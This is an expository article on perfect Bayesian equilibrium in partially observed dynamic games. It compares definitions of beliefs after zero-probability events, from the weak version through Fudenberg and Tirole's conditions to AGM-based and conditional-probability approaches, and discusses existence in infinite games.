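# Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in partially observed dynamic games, and the problem of existence in infinite games

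## Dynamic games in which players see only part of the state

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a solution concept for games that run over several periods and in which the players know different things. For example, a firm deciding whether to enter a market may not know the incumbent's costs, and two controllers on one power network may each read only their own noisy meters. The equilibrium gives each player a plan and beliefs about whatever that player cannot see. Each plan must be optimal given those beliefs at every point where the player might have to act. Such an equilibrium always exists in finite games, but it may not exist when prices, costs or measurements vary continuously, and game theorists have not settled what the definition should require in those games.

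### States, signals and private histories

The game has players $i = 1,\dots,N$ and periods $t = 1,\dots,T$. The state $x_t$ in each period includes whatever matters to the rest of play, and no player need see all of it. Each player receives a signal $s_t^i$ about the state and earlier moves. Part of the signal may be public, so that all players see it and know that all have seen it; the rest is private. The players then simultaneously choose actions $a_t^i$, each from a set of available actions. Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the lists of all players' signals and actions. Nature (chance) draws the first state from a distribution $p(x_1)$, each later state from the transition probabilities $p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)$, and the signals from $q(s_t\mid x_t,a_{t-1})$. At the end, each player $i$ receives a payoff $u_i$ that may depend on the whole course of play, though in many applications it is the sum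 of per-period payoffs.

Assuming simultaneous moves loses no generality, because when players take turns, the waiting player can be modelled as having only one available action, which is to wait. Myerson and Reny (2020) use essentially this setup in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*. Their class of games includes signalling games, principal-agent contracting games, and finitely repeated games with private monitoring.

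The full history $h_t = (x_1,s_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},x_t,s_t)$ records everything that has happened before the players act in period $t$. Player $i$ knows only the private history $h_t^i = (s_1^i,a_1^i,\dots,a_{t-1}^i,s_t^i)$, the record of that player's own signals and actions. Many full histories can be consistent with the same private history. The open-access textbook *Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015) gives the example of an employer with one vacancy and two candidates, Yvonne and Fran. The employer will phone one of them and, if she refuses, phone the other without mentioning the refusal. When Yvonne's phone rings, either she is the first choice or Fran has already refused. Her private history is the same in both cases, so she cannot follow the plan "accept only a first offer".

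Each private history $h_{t+1}^i$ contains $h_t^i$ and the action taken. This is perfect recall, the assumption that players never forget what they once knew or did. A behaviour strategy $\sigma_i$ gives, for each private history, a probability distribution $\sigma_i(\cdot\mid h_t^i)$ over the available actions. A mixed strategy is a single lottery over complete plans, held before play. If a player has two choices at one private history and three choices at each of three others, there are 54 complete plans, so specifying a mixed strategy takes 53 numbers and specifying a behaviour strategy takes 7. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that nothing is lost by using the shorter description under perfect recall, because for each mixed strategy some behaviour strategy produces the same distribution of play whatever the other players do. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem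 for Games in Product Form*, prove a version for continuous action sets, and also the converse, that the equivalence requires perfect recall.

A strategy profile $\sigma = (\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N)$ and nature's probabilities together fix the probability $P^\sigma(h)$ of every complete play $h$: one multiplies the probabilities of nature's draws and of the players' choices along the way. The expected payoff is then

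$$U_i(\sigma)=\sum_h P^\sigma(h)\,u_i(h),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when states, signals or actions form a continuum.

### The game tree and the control model

Economists usually draw such a game as a tree, following Kuhn, while control engineers write it as equations, and each term in one description has a counterpart in the other. In Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*, the state evolves according to $x_{t+1}=f_t(x_t,a_t,w_t)$, where $w_t$ is random noise. Further equations of the same type generate one common observation for all agents and a private one for each.

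| Term used here | Game tree | Control theory |
|---|---|---|
| full history | node | path of states, observations and actions |
| private history | information set | one agent's record of observations and actions |
| behaviour strategy | behavioural strategy | policy, or control law |
| transition and signal probabilities | chance moves | state and observation equations with noise |

An information set is a collection of nodes that the player about to move cannot tell apart. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) shows how to convert a partially observed game into a game tree. The construction makes every full history a node, puts simultaneous moves in sequence without letting the later mover see the earlier move, and groups histories that leave a player with the same record of actions and observations into an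 information set. Conversely, every tree with perfect recall comes from some partially observed game, provided its moves can be dated so that all the nodes in an information set have the same date. Trees that fail this condition are unusual, such as one in which the order of two players' moves depends on the path and neither player can tell who moved first.

Converting a game to a classical tree can lose information, because the tree records what players know only when they move. Kovařík and colleagues give two games with different public information that have the same classical tree. It is therefore better to start from signals when reasoning from common knowledge among all players. Tavafoghi and colleagues point out a small drawback of the state-space form. One has to explicitly rule out any belief in a state that no sequence of actions could have produced, whereas a tree has no node for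 such a state.

### Nash equilibrium and empty threats

A profile $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing strategy alone, that is, if $U_i(\sigma)\ge U_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative $\sigma_i'$, where $\sigma_{-i}$ is the other players' strategies. John Nash proved that every finite game has one if players may randomise. In the late 1960s John Harsanyi extended the idea to players who do not know one another's aims. According to Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, theorists had until then thought this difficulty insurmountable. In Harsanyi's construction, nature first draws a type, such as a cost or a taste, for each player and shows it only to that player. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game that begins with this draw.

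Both definitions judge a strategy by its expected payoff as seen from the start, so they can allow threats that a player would not want to carry out. The entry game in Kreps and Wilson (1982), *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, is about the smallest example. An entrant either stays out, which gives it 0 and the incumbent 2, or enters. After entry, the incumbent can acquiesce, which gives the entrant 1/2 and the incumbent 0, or fight, which gives them −1/2 and −1. (Kreps and Wilson leave two of these numbers as parameters; the values here are one admissible choice.) Entry followed by acquiescence is a Nash equilibrium, but so is the profile in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight entry. The entrant would lose 1/2 by entering, and the threat doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff because the incumbent never has to carry it out. Yet if the entrant did enter, fighting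 would give the incumbent −1, while acquiescing would give it 0.

Reinhard Selten's remedy was subgame perfection. A subgame consists of a node that is alone in its information set and everything that follows it, provided that no information set has nodes both inside and outside the subgame. A strategy profile is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game and of every subgame. In the entry game, the subgame after entry contains only the incumbent's decision, and the incumbent does better by acquiescing than by fighting. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the threat to fight, and the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is entry followed by acquiescence. Every finite game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

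In terms of signals, however, a subgame can start only at a history that everyone who has yet to move will know has happened. When players hold lasting private information, there may be no such history. In a variant of the entry game, the entrant can build a large plant, with the payoffs above, or a small one, which earns it 1/4 less in each case, and the incumbent sees that entry has occurred but not the size of the plant. The two nodes after entry now share an information set, so the game has no proper subgame and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect by default. Subgame perfection therefore no longer rules out "stay out, or be fought", although fighting is the incumbent's worse reply to either plant. Bonanno describes a three-player game with the same defect and explains that the bad move is dominated as a choice once the player has to make it, but not as a strategy chosen in advance.

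Kreps and Wilson faced this problem in a game where an incumbent meets a series of entrants. Each entrant sees all past moves but does not know whether the incumbent is weak, with the payoffs above, or strong, meaning that it profits from a fight. The only proper subgames are the incumbent's replies to the last entrant. Kreps and Wilson found subgame perfection inadequate and instead used sequential equilibrium, which requires optimal play at every information set and so must specify players' beliefs there.

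### Bayes' rule and events of probability zero

To say whether a reply is optimal at an information set with several nodes, one needs the probability of each node. Bayes' rule supplies it where it can. The probability that full history $h_t$ lies behind private history $h_t^i$ is

$$P^\sigma(h_t\mid h_t^i)=\frac{P^\sigma(h_t)}{P^\sigma(h_t^i)},$$

where the denominator adds up the probabilities of all the full histories that would have left player $i$ with that record. Suppose the entrant builds large with probability 1/8, builds small with probability 3/8 and otherwise stays out. Entry then has probability 1/2, and an incumbent who sees it should put 1/4 on a large plant and 3/4 on a small one.

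Now suppose the entrant's strategy is to stay out with certainty. Both numerators and the denominator are then 0, so the formula is undefined. The private history "someone has entered" is off path, meaning that play reaches it with probability zero when everyone follows the profile.

Tavafoghi and colleagues explain why the analysis of a game must specify what players would do in situations that do not arise, while the analysis of a team need not. Members of a team share one objective and agree on their strategies beforehand, so they can leave those actions unspecified. In a game, the entrant stays out because of what it expects to happen if it enters, so we cannot judge whether staying out is wise without specifying what the players would do after entry.

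The belief chosen where Bayes' rule does not determine one can decide the outcome. Suppose the incumbent gains 1 by fighting a small plant but still loses 1 by fighting a large one. If it assigns a probability above one half to a small plant, it will fight, and the entrant does best to stay out. If it assigns a probability below one half, it will acquiesce, and the entrant does best to build a large plant. When the entrant is certain to stay out, Bayes' rule permits either belief.

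In the game with a series of entrants, Kreps and Wilson note that Bayes' rule does not apply when the incumbent acquiesces although its strategy was to fight for certain, or when it fights although the entrants are already sure that it is weak. In both cases they assume that later entrants conclude the incumbent is weak. They admit that this assumption is somewhat arbitrary, but the equilibrium limits what they can assume. In their worked example, the entrants start with a probability of 1/10 that the incumbent is strong. Acquiescence early in the series has to lower that probability below 1/16, since otherwise a weak incumbent would rather acquiesce than fight, and the strategies would no longer form an equilibrium.

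### What can be infinite

Every set in the examples so far is finite, and Tavafoghi and colleagues assume finite sets throughout their model, partly to keep the mathematics simple. Applied models often use infinite sets. Firms choose prices and quantities from a continuum, and a bargainer may propose any division of a sum of money. With a continuum of offers, one can find the best offer by calculus, and the answer does not depend on the smallest unit of currency. In engineering, positions and voltages are real numbers, and the standard model with linear equations and Gaussian noise is tractable largely because beliefs in it often reduce to a mean and a covariance. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026) write in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* that many and perhaps most economic applications call for a continuum of actions.

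A game can be infinite in several ways, which cause different problems. An infinite horizon alone causes little trouble for the treatment of beliefs, because with finitely many actions in each period, a strategy can still give every action positive probability at every private history.

Bayes' rule is harder to apply when there is a continuum of states, types or signals. If nature draws a cost uniformly between 0 and 1, each particular cost has probability zero, and so does each signal that reveals it. Bayes' rule then gives 0/0 even when no player has deviated, which did not happen in the finite game. Replacing probabilities with densities often fixes the formula, as when a meter measures the state with Gaussian error. But densities do not determine beliefs on sets of signals whose total probability is zero, and a deviating player may be able to produce those signals.

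When a player has a continuum of actions, some deviations have probability zero whatever the players' strategies, because a probability distribution can give positive probability to at most countably many of them. In a finite game, one can let every player tremble, placing a small probability on each unused action, so that play reaches every information set with positive probability and Bayes' rule applies everywhere. Sequential equilibrium relies on these trembles, and for this reason Greinecker and colleagues describe it as undefined once a player has a continuum of choices.

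Researchers still decide case by case what an equilibrium should require of behaviour and belief off path when neither Bayes' rule nor a simple tremble settles the matter. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight* (2026) concerns two opponents who each choose when to stop, one of them lacking information that the other has. It introduces its own definition, on the grounds that no applicable one was known from the literature. Even once the requirement is fixed, there may be no strategy profile that meets it. Myerson and Reny noted in 2020 that economists had been using various forms of perfect Bayesian equilibrium in infinite games without a general theorem that one exists. Greinecker and colleagues exhibit a two-player game, with one action drawn from an interval and continuous payoffs, that lacks even a Nash equilibrium.

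## What a perfect Bayesian equilibrium is

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium has to specify the players' beliefs as well as their strategies, because Bayes' rule gives no belief after a move that had probability zero. Game theorists agree on how to judge a strategy given the player's beliefs, but not on which beliefs to allow. The most permissive definition allows some of the empty threats that subgame perfection rules out.

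### Assessments and sequential rationality

A belief system $\mu$ gives, for each private history $h_t^i$, a probability distribution $\mu(\cdot\mid h_t^i)$ over the full histories that could have produced it. An assessment is a pair $(\sigma,\mu)$ of a strategy profile and a belief system. In a finite game, player $i$'s expected payoff from $h_t^i$ onwards is

$$U_i(\sigma\mid h_t^i,\mu)=\sum_{h_t}\mu(h_t\mid h_t^i)\sum_{h}P^\sigma(h\mid h_t)\,u_i(h).$$

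Here $P^\sigma(h\mid h_t)$ multiplies the probabilities of only those moves that come after $h_t$. The inner sum is the payoff player $i$ would expect if $h_t$ were the true history, and the outer sum averages over the histories that player $i$ considers possible. The assessment is sequentially rational if

$$U_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}\mid h_t^i,\mu)\ \ge\ U_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}\mid h_t^i,\mu)$$

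for every player $i$, every private history $h_t^i$ at which $i$ moves, and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i'$. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, a set of MIT lecture notes, states the same inequality for information sets. It takes the beliefs as given, so a player with absurd beliefs can still be sequentially rational.

Checking every alternative strategy would take a lot of work, but Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, proves that in a finite game it is enough to check changes of a single action, one private history at a time, provided that each player updates by Bayes' rule from one private history to the next wherever the rule applies. A game in Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, shows why this condition matters. Player 1 has one of two types. After an unexpected move by player 1, player 2 can stop and earn 1, or continue and then guess player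 1's type, earning 3 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose player 2 plans to stop, and is sure of one type before continuing but would be sure of the other type afterwards. Changing only one decision doesn't look profitable, because continuing would lead to a guess that player 2 now believes is wrong. But changing both decisions, by continuing and then guessing the first type, would earn 3 under its current belief. Bayes' rule excludes this pair of beliefs, since player 2 learns nothing about player 1 from its own decision to continue. If its belief stays the same, continuing is worth at least 3/2, so player 2 never stops.

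### The weak version

A weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a sequentially rational assessment whose beliefs meet a minimal requirement. On path, they must equal the probabilities $P^\sigma(h_t\mid h_t^i)$ given by Bayes' rule, and off path they can be anything. Bonanno (2016), in *Exploring the Gap between Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium*, calls the same concept weak sequential equilibrium.

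Every such equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, because players who hold correct beliefs and play optimally at every private history they reach cannot gain by changing their plans at the start. The weak version also rules out the threat to fight that subgame perfection allowed in the entry game with two plant sizes, because fighting is not optimal under any belief about the plant.

### The weak version and the entry game

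In another entry game the weak version does worse than subgame perfection. The entrant stays out, which gives it 0 and the incumbent 2, or enters. After entry the two firms choose at the same time whether to fight or accommodate, with these payoffs (the entrant's first):

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant fights | −3, −1 | 1, −2 |
| Entrant accommodates | −2, −1 | 3, 1 |

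Consider the profile in which the entrant stays out and would accommodate if it did enter, while the incumbent would fight. In a tree with the entrant's choice drawn first, the incumbent's information set has two nodes, one for each thing the entrant may have just done. Let $q$ be the probability the incumbent assigns to the entrant having chosen to fight. Fighting gives the incumbent −1 in either case, and accommodating gives it

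$$-2q+1\cdot(1-q)=1-3q.$$

Fighting is therefore optimal if $q\ge 2/3$. Since the entrant stays out, the information set is off path, and the weak version permits any $q$ there, including $q=1$. The entrant's choices are also optimal, because against an incumbent that fights, accommodating after entry gives −2 and fighting gives −3, while staying out gives 0. So the profile, together with the belief that an entrant would fight, is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

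It is not subgame perfect. The play that follows entry is a subgame, and whatever the incumbent does there, the entrant does better to accommodate. It gets 3 rather than 1 if the incumbent accommodates, and −2 rather than −3 if the incumbent fights. The incumbent's best reply is to accommodate too, which gives it 1 rather than −1. This is the subgame's only Nash equilibrium, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium the entrant enters and earns 3.

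The problem is that the incumbent's belief contradicts the entrant's strategy. The entrant would accommodate after entry, yet the incumbent is at least two-thirds sure that the entrant would fight. Nothing the incumbent has seen supports this belief, because the only surprise was the entry itself.

The result also depends on how the tree is drawn. Suppose the incumbent's node comes first and the entrant then moves without seeing the incumbent's choice. This is the same game, since only the order in which the tree shows two simultaneous moves has changed. But the incumbent now has a single node and uses the entrant's strategy to predict the entrant's move, so it accommodates, and the equilibrium with no entry disappears. Watson considers it a defect in a solution concept to predict different outcomes for strategically equivalent games.

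### Fudenberg and Tirole's definition

Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, gave a stronger definition for finite multi-stage games with observed actions and independent types. As in Harsanyi's construction, nature first draws a private type $\theta_i$ for each player. The draws are independent, each from a distribution $p_i$ that gives every type positive probability, and nature makes no later move. In every period the players choose actions simultaneously, and then everyone observes all the actions. The public record at the start of period $t$ is $c_t=(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$. Player $i$'s private history is $(\theta_i,c_t)$, so player $i$ knows everything about the past except the other players' types.

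An assessment of such a game is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if it is sequentially rational and its beliefs start from the distributions $p_i$ and satisfy four further conditions. A small example shows how each condition limits what players can believe. Two builders, A and B, are each reliable with probability 1/2. In the first period, each may offer a warranty while two clients, C and D, watch. In the candidate equilibrium, neither builder offers a warranty, whatever its type, so any warranty would be unexpected.

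Beliefs about different players must be independent, and they must not vary with the believer's own type:

$$\mu_i(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i,c_t)=\prod_{j\ne i}\mu_i(\theta_j\mid c_t).$$

Suppose both builders offer warranties and C still believes that each is reliable with probability 1/2. C can commission a project that costs 1 and pays 3 if both builders are reliable, and nothing otherwise. Under independence, the project succeeds with probability 1/4, and C expects to lose 1/4. Without the independence condition, C could believe that the builders are either both reliable or both unreliable. The probability of success would then be 1/2, and C would expect to gain 1/2, although nothing connects the two builders.

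Players must also apply Bayes' rule from one period to the next, even after a surprise:

$$\mu_i(\theta_j\mid c_t,a_t)=\frac{\mu_i(\theta_j\mid c_t)\,\sigma_j(a_t^j\mid\theta_j,c_t)}{\sum_{\theta_j'}\mu_i(\theta_j'\mid c_t)\,\sigma_j(a_t^j\mid\theta_j',c_t)}$$

whenever the denominator is positive. The public record $c_t$ may itself have had probability zero. Say that A has offered a warranty and C puts 1/2 on A being reliable. By A's strategy, a reliable builder would now finish on time for certain and an unreliable one half the time. If A finishes on time, C's belief must rise to 2/3. Under the weak version C could conclude that A is certainly unreliable, because the whole sequence of events is off path. In Ohio State's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes, the belief formed after a surprise serves as the basis for all later updating, until the player contradicts its strategy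 again.

A third condition forbids inferences about one player from another player's move. If two action profiles $a_t$ and $\hat a_t$ contain the same action by player $j$, then

$$\mu_i(\theta_j\mid c_t,a_t)=\mu_i(\theta_j\mid c_t,\hat a_t).$$

When $j$'s action had positive probability, the updating formula already guarantees this, because the only action in the formula is $j$'s. The condition adds a restriction when $j$'s action had probability zero. Suppose B unexpectedly offers a warranty. C may then believe that B is reliable or unreliable, but must hold the same belief whether or not A also offers one. A knows nothing about B's type, so A's choice cannot reveal it. Economists call this condition "no signalling what you don't know".

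Finally, players must agree about third parties, so that $\mu_i(\theta_k\mid c_t)=\mu_j(\theta_k\mid c_t)$ for any two players $i$ and $j$ other than $k$. Suppose C wants to hire A if the chance that A is reliable is at least 1/3, while D requires 2/3. After a surprise warranty from A, D cannot hire A in equilibrium while C refuses, because D would have to be more optimistic about A than C is, although both have seen the same thing.

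Agreement is the most disputable of the four. Manea asks why different players should have the same theory about an event that was not supposed to happen, and gives the usual reply that equilibrium analysis already assumes players share correct conjectures about one another's strategies. This reply is weaker off path, where players could not have learned from experience of play to share the same conjectures. Battigalli's definition omits agreement. It also applies Bayes' rule to the other players' actions jointly, so after one player's surprising action, the rule no longer restricts beliefs about any of them. He treats agreement and independent updating as extra requirements that give stronger versions of the concept.

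The entry game belongs to Fudenberg and Tirole's class, with a single type for each firm. The firms choose simultaneously, within one period, whether to fight or accommodate, so the incumbent has no past move to hold a belief about and must reply to the entrant's actual strategy. The only perfect Bayesian equilibrium is entry followed by mutual accommodation.

### What the conditions leave free

Even in this class, the definition often allows many equilibria. The Ohio State notes work through Michael Spence's model of education, in which a worker knows their own productivity $\theta$ and chooses a level of education $e$. An employer sees $e$, but not $\theta$, and pays a wage $w$ equal to the productivity it expects. The worker's payoff is $w-e/\theta$, so the same level of education reduces a more productive worker's payoff by less. Education does not increase output. Let productivity be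 1 or 2 with equal probability.

In one family of equilibria, both types choose the same education level $e^*$ and receive the average wage, 3/2. The employer takes any other level as a sign of low productivity and pays 1. The less productive worker will stay at $e^*$ instead of dropping to zero if $3/2-e^*\ge 1$, so $e^*$ can be any level up to 1/2. In another family, the less productive worker gets no education and a wage of 1, while the more productive one chooses $e_H$ and earns 2. The less productive worker does not gain by imitating the other if $2-e_H\le 1$, and the more productive one does not gain by choosing no education if $2-e_H/2\ge 1$, so $e_H$ can be any level from 1 to 2.

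None of the four conditions restricts these beliefs further, because only one player has a type, only one other player forms a belief about it, and that player updates once. In such a game, the weak version and Fudenberg and Tirole's version permit exactly the same beliefs.

### When the definition coincides with sequential equilibrium

Sequential equilibrium allows only beliefs that are limits of those given by Bayes' rule when players make small trembles, as the trembles vanish. Such beliefs satisfy all four conditions, so every sequential equilibrium in this class of games is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Fudenberg and Tirole proved that the converse holds if each player has at most two possible types, or if the game has only two periods. With more types and more periods, the four conditions can allow beliefs that sequential equilibrium rules out.

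An example with a seller who has three possible costs shows how the gap arises. The cost is low, medium or high, each with probability 1/3. In period 1, a low-cost seller quotes a price and the other two types withdraw, so a buyer who sees a quote is sure that the cost is low. In period 2, a low-cost seller keeps its price unchanged. If a medium-cost or high-cost seller had quoted, it would raise or cut its price, with probability 1/2 each. In period 3, the buyer responds.

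Now suppose the price changes. The buyer had given positive probability only to the low-cost type, which never changes its price, so Bayes' rule does not apply and the four conditions do not restrict the new belief. The buyer may be certain that the cost is high after a rise and middling after a cut. Trembles cannot produce both beliefs. Let the middling type quote by mistake with probability $\varepsilon_M$ and the high type with probability $\varepsilon_H$. The middling type is as likely as the high type to raise the price, and as likely to cut it, so the odds of middling against high are close to $\varepsilon_M/\varepsilon_H$ after either change. This ratio must go to zero for the buyer to be certain of a high cost after a rise, but to infinity for the buyer to be certain of a middling cost after a cut.

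So the four conditions do not track the relative likelihood of two types that both have probability zero. With only two types, both cannot have probability zero. If the seller's cost were either low or high, one could obtain any belief after a rise and any belief after a cut by choosing the low-cost seller's trembles towards each separately. In a two-period game, players form their last beliefs after one round of moves, starting from a prior that gives every type positive probability, so they never have to revise a belief that has ruled out some types.

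One can close the gap by deriving all beliefs from a conditional probability system. This assigns a probability $\zeta(X\mid Y)$ conditional on every nonempty event $Y$, including events of probability zero, and satisfies

$$\zeta(X\mid Z)=\zeta(X\mid Y)\,\zeta(Y\mid Z)\qquad\text{for } X\subset Y\subset Z.$$

Such a system contains the odds of middling against high before the price changes, and the buyer must keep using them afterward. Watson shows that if beliefs take this form and players' updating meets a fairly mild condition, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Fudenberg and Tirole's class has a sequential equilibrium with the same distribution of outcomes.

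### The restrictions on the game

The definition relies on every feature of its class of games. If players cannot see one another's actions, they need beliefs about past actions as well as types, but the four conditions cover only beliefs about types. The Ohio State notes therefore treat the concept as undefined for games with unobservable actions.

Correlated types cause a different difficulty. If two oil companies have each tested their own half of a field, an unexpectedly high bid from one is a good reason to raise the estimated value of the other's half. Beliefs then no longer have the product form, and a rule against ever inferring one player's type from another player's moves would be wrong.

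Watson gives an example in which nature does more than draw types. A state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sender who doesn't know the state chooses a test, and a receiver sees both the test and its result. The receiver then chooses action 0, which gives it a payoff of 0, or action 1, which gives it 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender always wants action 1. The sender's best test gives the result "1" whenever the state is 1 and half the time when the state is 0. After a result of "1", the receiver assigns probability 2/3 to state 1, is indifferent between the two actions, and takes action 1. The receiver therefore takes action 1 with probability 3/4 overall.

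There is nevertheless a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the sender chooses a fully revealing test and gets the action it wants only half the time. If it switched to the better test and the report was "1", the receiver would become certain that the state was 0. The receiver would thus infer from the switch something the sender does not know. Fudenberg and Tirole's third condition captures the right objection to this inference, but their definition does not apply because this is not a multi-stage game with observed actions. Partially observed dynamic games typically violate several of the restrictions at once. The state keeps changing after the first period, players learn about it privately, and their signals are correlated because they concern the same state.

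Finiteness also matters. The definition still works in the education model, where the worker chooses from a continuum of education levels, because the worker has only two types and each equilibrium uses at most two levels. If a continuum of types each chose a different level, Bayes' formula, applied literally, would let the employer believe anything even when no one had deviated. Jung (2010), in *Perfect Regular Equilibrium*, notes that perfect Bayesian equilibria are subgame perfect in finite games with observed actions but may not be when types and strategies form a continuum.

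Economists use the term "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" for games far outside the class for which Fudenberg and Tirole defined it. The game theorist Igal Milchtaich calls the general notion "somewhat nebulous", and Battigalli writes that no version of it is universally accepted. Watson examined ten articles about games where one player informs others or designs the rules for them, published in five leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023. By his count, one did not formally define the perfect Bayesian equilibrium it used, and seven did not analyse a fully specified game.

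## Competing definitions of what players believe after an unexpected move

Many economists define perfect Bayesian equilibrium as one in which players choose optimally given their beliefs and form those beliefs by Bayes' rule whenever possible. Fudenberg and Tirole's four conditions make this precise for games in which players see one another's actions and only their types are private. In other games this definition can have more than one meaning, and theorists have proposed several general definitions to replace it. These differ mainly in how much of the equilibrium a player should still trust after an event that has probability zero in equilibrium.

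### What "whenever possible" leaves open

The economists González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez pointed out that in some games it is unclear what "whenever possible" means. The trouble can arise when play may reach one player either through another player's move or by a route that avoids it. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, gives a game of this kind. Player 1 can stop at once, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and the others 0, or choose $a$ or $b$. After $b$, player 2 chooses $d$ or $e$. Player 3 then chooses $f$ or $g$ without knowing which of three things has happened. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are:

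| | Player 3 chooses $f$ | Player 3 chooses $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| $b$, then $d$ | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| $b$, then $e$ | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose player 1's strategy is to stop, player 2's is to choose $d$, and player 3's is to choose $f$. Player 3 does better with $g$ than with $f$ after either $a$ or $d$, so $f$ makes sense only if player 3 thinks $e$ is likely enough, even though player 2's strategy excludes $e$.

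Whether player 3 may assign positive probability to $e$ depends on where we apply Bayes' rule. From the start of the game, player 3 moves with probability zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and any belief is allowed. From player 2's node, play is certain to reach player 3 through $d$, so Bayes' rule excludes $e$, although it does not determine how likely it is that player 2 moved at all. Where we apply the rule affects the outcome, because if player 3 has to play $g$, player 1 will choose $a$ and everyone will get 2. Subgame perfection does not settle the question, because player 3 does not know whether player 2 has moved and the game therefore has no proper subgame.

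According to Watson, González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez propose to fix this by requiring the weak version of the equilibrium in every part of the game that players know they have entered. This does not rule out the equilibrium with $f$, because player 3 does not know whether play has passed through player 2, but each of the four definitions below does. The four differ on cases in which one player's unexpected move might be related to another's.

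### Two surprises in an investment game

*Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) gives an example that distinguishes the definitions. Firms A and B decide simultaneously whether to invest, and then firm C decides. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. In the equilibrium, all three firms invest and each earns 3/2.

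C sees what B did but not what A did. Suppose B unexpectedly stays out. By investing, C gains 1/2 if A invested and loses 1/2 if A stayed out too. C should therefore invest if it assigns probability at least 1/2 to A having invested.

In a variant of this game, C observes only a report that at least one of the other two firms stayed out. C again gains 1/2 by investing if exactly one of them stayed out, and loses 1/2 if both did.

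In sequential equilibrium the players tremble independently, so when C sees B stay out, it must remain certain that A invested. After the report, C must believe that exactly one firm stayed out, because two trembles become vanishingly rare compared with one, but it may hold any belief about which firm it was. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows C any belief in either case.

### Ranking histories by plausibility

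Bonanno starts from a theory of how a person should revise their beliefs after learning something that contradicts them. The theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed it in the 1980s. Bonanno applies it to games by ranking all histories from most to least plausible before considering probabilities. A player who receives surprising news then believes that one of the most plausible histories consistent with it has occurred.

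Write $h\precsim h'$ if history $h$ is at least as plausible as $h'$, $h\sim h'$ if they are equally plausible, and $ha$ for $h$ followed by action $a$. Adding an action can never make a history more plausible. At every decision some action must leave plausibility unchanged, and it must do so at every history in the same information set. Chance moves always leave it unchanged. An assessment $(\sigma,\mu)$ is AGM-consistent if some ranking of this kind satisfies

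$$\sigma(a)>0 \iff ha\sim h,\qquad\qquad \mu(h)>0 \iff h\precsim h' \text{ for every } h' \text{ in the same information set.}$$

Within each level of plausibility, there must then be a probability distribution over the histories that players consider possible. This distribution must agree with $\sigma$ along every path, and players must obtain their beliefs by conditioning it on their information sets. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense is a sequentially rational assessment that meets both requirements.

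In the game with three routes to player 3, the history $b$ is as plausible as $b$ followed by $d$, and more plausible than $b$ followed by $e$. So $e$ can never be among player 3's most plausible explanations.

In the investment game, B's strategy is to invest, and B does not see A's choice. B's staying out must therefore reduce plausibility whatever A did. This makes "both stayed out" less plausible than "only A stayed out", so C cannot believe it after the report. But when C sees B stay out, C must compare "only B stayed out" with "both stayed out", and the ranking may make either one more plausible. C can therefore believe that A stayed out too.

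This belief gets through because the ranking has an order but no distances. Suppose a number $F(h)$ measures how implausible each history is, and a given action always adds the same amount:

$$F(ha)-F(h)=F(h'a)-F(h')\quad\text{for } h,h' \text{ in the same information set.}$$

B's staying out then reduces plausibility by the same amount whether A stayed out or invested. "Both stayed out" involves two deviations, so it must be less plausible than "only B stayed out". Bonanno shows that the beliefs in every sequential equilibrium come from a ranking with such a scale. Without the scale, the definition is strictly weaker than sequential equilibrium and strictly stronger than subgame perfection.

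Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium of this type. Bonanno defines the concept only for finite games and proves no existence theorem for infinite ones.

### One common system of conditional probabilities

Merotto and Wolitzky want to require as little as possible beyond Bayes' rule itself. All players' beliefs must come from one conditional probability system $\zeta$, the device that Watson used to close the gap with sequential equilibrium. Let $Z(h)$ be the set of complete plays that pass through history $h$, and $Z(h^i)$ the set that pass through player $i$'s private history $h^i$. The beliefs must satisfy

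$$\mu(h\mid h^i)=\zeta\big(Z(h)\mid Z(h^i)\big),$$

and, for every later history $h'$ that continues $h$,

$$\mu(h\mid h^i)>0\ \Longrightarrow\ \zeta\big(Z(h')\mid Z(h)\big)=P^\sigma(h'\mid h).$$

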